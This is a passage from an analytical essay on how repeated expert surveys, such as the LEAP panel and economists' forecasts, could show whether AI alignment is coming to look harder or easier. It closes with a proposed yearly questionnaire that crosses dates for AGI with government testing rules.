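Both developers could truthfully report a risk of 0.2%, but once their models became capable enough, A's would be 25 times as dangerous as B's. METR's conclusion makes Anthropic's July models look more like A's than B's, though the review doesn't put numbers on the steps.

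Limited capability may not be reassuring for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after a separate assessment with much more access to private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

An advantage of asking respondents to assume AGI is that they can't give a low answer on the grounds that AI is still too weak. But they still have to judge whether present methods will work on stronger systems. Anthropic's report lists this uncertainty among its limitations, since capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

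### What the expert panel has repeated so far

LEAP, the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, is the most promising source of repeated answers. In the April and May 2026 survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it comes this century. That survey was also the first to repeat a question from the panel's opening wave in summer 2025. Respondents forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

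| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |

These increases are modest, but about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Following the same people makes this a much better comparison than most in the field. However, it can't show whether alignment looks harder or easier, because AI could reach level 9 by curing most diseases or by killing most people.

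The panel's catastrophe question, asked a month later, was conditional on the speed of AI progress by 2030, not on a date for AGI or a policy. The survey also didn't ask how government restrictions on AI releases would affect the risk. The Institute's summary includes no earlier answers to the catastrophe question, so it can't show whether the panel's forecasts changed.

The answers do give an idea of how much a change in expected speed could move a headline. Suppose an expert who holds both median views for 2100, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, shifts ten percentage points of probability from slow progress to rapid:

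0.10 × (10% − 2%) = 0.8 points

The expert's headline forecast for 2100 would rise by 0.8 points even though the expert considers each kind of progress as dangerous as before. If the next survey showed a similar rise, it would be a mistake to attribute it to pessimism about alignment without first checking whether the expected speed of progress had changed.

Questions about smaller disasters will resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies an overall chance of about 31%. But respondents most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.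 A rise in this forecast could therefore reflect careless engineering or more capable criminals, even if alignment looks no harder than before.

### What economists disagree about

A survey on a different subject comes closer to the design needed. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked respondents how likely each was. The respondents then forecast economic outcomes both overall and under each scenario.

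| Economists' answers | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Nothing assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Median forecast of yearly US growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The average of the three growth forecasts, weighted by the probability of each scenario, is 2.5%, the same as the economists' overall forecast. Medians don't have to agree this well, so the match is an encouraging sign that people used the scenarios consistently.

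Karger and colleagues then asked whether economists disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about how it will affect the economy. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the disagreement was about the pace of AI progress. To test this, Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, including each person's range of uncertainty, and divided the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts.

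| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement. Together they account for 16.4% of the variance, and about a fiftieth of that comes from the speed of AI progress. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within scenarios rises to 39.7% of the variance, while disagreement about the scenarios stays at 0.2%.

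The second row may include some hidden disagreement about AI. Each scenario combined progress in research, coding and robotics, so two economists who assumed rapid progress could have pictured different machines. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because people who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. They also had to exclude 11% to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, because the curves they fitted to the overall forecast and the rapid-progress forecast were incompatible.

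The number in the fourth row is small partly because the economists expected similar growth in every scenario. If rapid progress adds little more than a percentage point to growth, people can disagree strongly about how likely it is and still make similar growth forecasts. LEAP's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe five times as likely, so disagreement about the speed of progress could matter more for forecasts of catastrophe.

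The 2022 tournament's follow-up survey allows a rough check, because the two-part split works for two groups as well as for two dates. The experts' median headline was about 1.8 points higher than the superforecasters'. Using each group's median chance of AGI by 2070, its risk given AGI and its implied risk without AGI:

Weights: 0.07 × (3.5 − 0.55) = 0.2 points

Conditional risks: 0.165 × 5 + 0.835 × 0.89 = 1.6 points

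The expected date of AGI accounts for only about an eighth of the gap. That share is imprecise because it is calculated from medians, but it would have to be several times larger for dates to be the main source of disagreement.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of written arguments, supports a similar conclusion. It traces opposing views on existential risk from AI back to the premises where they diverge. Of these root disagreements, 40.1% were about what causes what and 25.7% were about forecasts. Forecasts were still overrepresented, since they made up only 10.7% of all the premises.

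The economics study also includes a hint of how answers change over time. LEAP members surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than the study's own respondents had, but forecast similar economic outcomes. This may mean that beliefs about the speed of progress had changed while beliefs about its consequences had not. The two samples contained different people, though, so they may have differed about speed all along.

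### Conditions, panels and definitions that change

A repeated question can lose its value even if nobody changes a word of it. In 2022, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, so assuming it took them a long way from the future they expected. Since a conditional forecast can't exceed the headline divided by the chance of the condition, it has less room to rise above the headline as AGI by 2070 becomes more likely:

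| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Largest possible increase over the headline |
|---|---|
| 13% | 7.7 times |
| 60% | 1.7 times |
| 95% | 1.05 times |

Someone with a 10% headline forecast who gives AGI by 2070 a 95% chance can't consistently give more than 10.5% when told to assume AGI by then, so the conditional question is almost the same as the headline question. The opposite condition, no AGI by 2070, also becomes stranger. In 2022 most superforecasters would have seen it as an ordinary future. To someone who is 95% sure of AGI, it suggests a worldwide ban, a terrible war or an unforeseen technical obstacle.

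A conditional forecast can also change because time rules out some of the cases it covers. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it did, and a 45% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2070, with a 10% risk. The risk given AGI by 2070 was then 12%. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2026, that risk falls to 10% because the most dangerous dates have passed, even if the forecaster has learned nothing about alignment.

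Conditions that describe AI's abilities can become outdated within weeks. In LEAP's spring survey, experts forecast a METR benchmark that measures the longest software tasks, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A scenario written to describe slow progress by 2030 could easily be reached well before then.

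The definition of AGI can also change between survey waves. LEAP's main definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote to the Institute's summary describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher standard. If one wave used the first definition and the next used the second, expected dates would probably move later, and a reader might mistake this for growing scepticism among the experts.

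People leaving the panel can have the same effect. Suppose 60 members put the risk at 2% and 40 put it at 20%, for an average of 9.2%. If half of the worried members stop answering, the average falls to 6.5% although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only people who answered both surveys avoids this, but those who stay may react to news differently from those who leave. Karger and colleagues dealt with a related problem by giving more weight to economists from underrepresented regions and levels of experience. A catastrophe survey could use members' first forecasts in the same way, giving the remaining worried members more weight to make up for those who left.

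A small panel can miss a real change because people's answers also vary randomly. Suppose each person's answer typically moves up or down by ten points between surveys for random reasons. With 50 people, the average change has a random error of about 10 / √50 = 1.4 points. A real change has to be roughly twice that to stand out, so a panel of 50 could barely detect the fall of 2.8 points in the first example. With 264 people, the random error is about 0.6 points.

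### A questionnaire to repeat every year

A useful questionnaire would cross two periods for the arrival of AGI with two policies. The policy should be one that can remain in force while developers build AGI. Crossing early AGI with a halt to AI training would mostly select the halts that failed. Compulsory testing works better:

> Suppose that between 2029 and 2033 someone builds the first AI system able to do 95% of the paid work people do on computers, as well as a typical professional and at no greater cost. Suppose also that from the end of 2028 the United States and China forbid developers from using their most powerful new models, even internally, until government inspectors have tested them, and that both countries enforce this rule. What is the probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by the end of 2060? What is the probability that it does so because people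 have lost control of AI systems?

A second version would have AGI arrive between 2034 and 2043. Two more would use the same two periods but assume that neither country adopts a testing rule before AGI arrives. Everything else, including AGI before 2029 or a rule in only one country, would go into a fifth category. Respondents would estimate the chance of each category and the total risk in each, and the survey software would show them the headline forecast these answers imply.

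The fixed end date gives early AGI longer to do harm than late AGI. This would skew a comparison between the two periods, but the main comparison is between the answers a person gives to the same question in different years. A common end date also lets the five categories add up to a headline forecast.

The periods should also be fixed. If respondents were asked to assume AGI "within five years of today", each new survey would allow an extra year of safety research, and the risk might fall even if that research went as expected. With fixed years, respondents have already allowed for the progress they expect. A fall in their risk estimates then suggests that something has gone better than expected, which is closer to what it means for alignment to look easier than before.

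Two further questions would help interpret the answers. The first would repeat the version with early AGI and no testing rule, but add that developers spend a tenth of their computing power on safety research, to hold safety effort roughly constant. This detail makes the condition less likely, so the answer should be left out of the headline calculation. The second would be about the risk of a comparable catastrophe unrelated to AI. Each person would give sixteen numbers across the whole questionnaire.

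| Change between surveys | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The headline changes but the risks in the four combinations don't | People expect different dates or policies |
| Risk falls only where governments enforce testing | People have more confidence in the inspectors |
| Risk falls only if AGI comes late | People expect more from later research |
| Total AI risk falls but the risk from loss of control doesn't | People are less worried about misuse |
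| AI and non-AI risks fall by the same proportion | People are more optimistic in general, or use small probabilities differently |
| Risk from loss of control falls in all four combinations and with effort held constant, while non-AI risk doesn't | Alignment looks easier |

The last pattern would be good evidence if it appeared among the same people and the changes were larger than the variation found by asking some of them twice within a few weeks. The forecast that assumes early AGI and no testing rule deserves the most attention, because respondents can't count on extra time or government inspectors to reduce the risk. If the pattern were the same except that every risk from loss of control rose, it would suggest that alignment looks harder.

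Respondents should also explain any large change in their forecasts. Karger and colleagues used a language model to identify the main reasons in their respondents' written explanations and checked the results by hand. The same method could show whether people who lowered their forecasts mention new results on alignment or something else, such as a change of leadership at an AI company. Whoever sorts the reasons shouldn't see the forecasts, or they may find the explanation they expect.

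The first period begins in 2029, so the organisers would soon need a replacement question. They could ask the old and new versions together for one year and use each person's two answers to connect the series. Without that overlap, they couldn't tell whether the answers changed because people had changed their minds or because the question was different.

Panellists read the same news and may all change their minds for the same bad reason, so their answers also need an outside check. Reviews like METR's could provide one. A fall in the panel's forecasts would be much more convincing if reviewers began to judge that models capable of causing a catastrophe were safe because of their training and safeguards.
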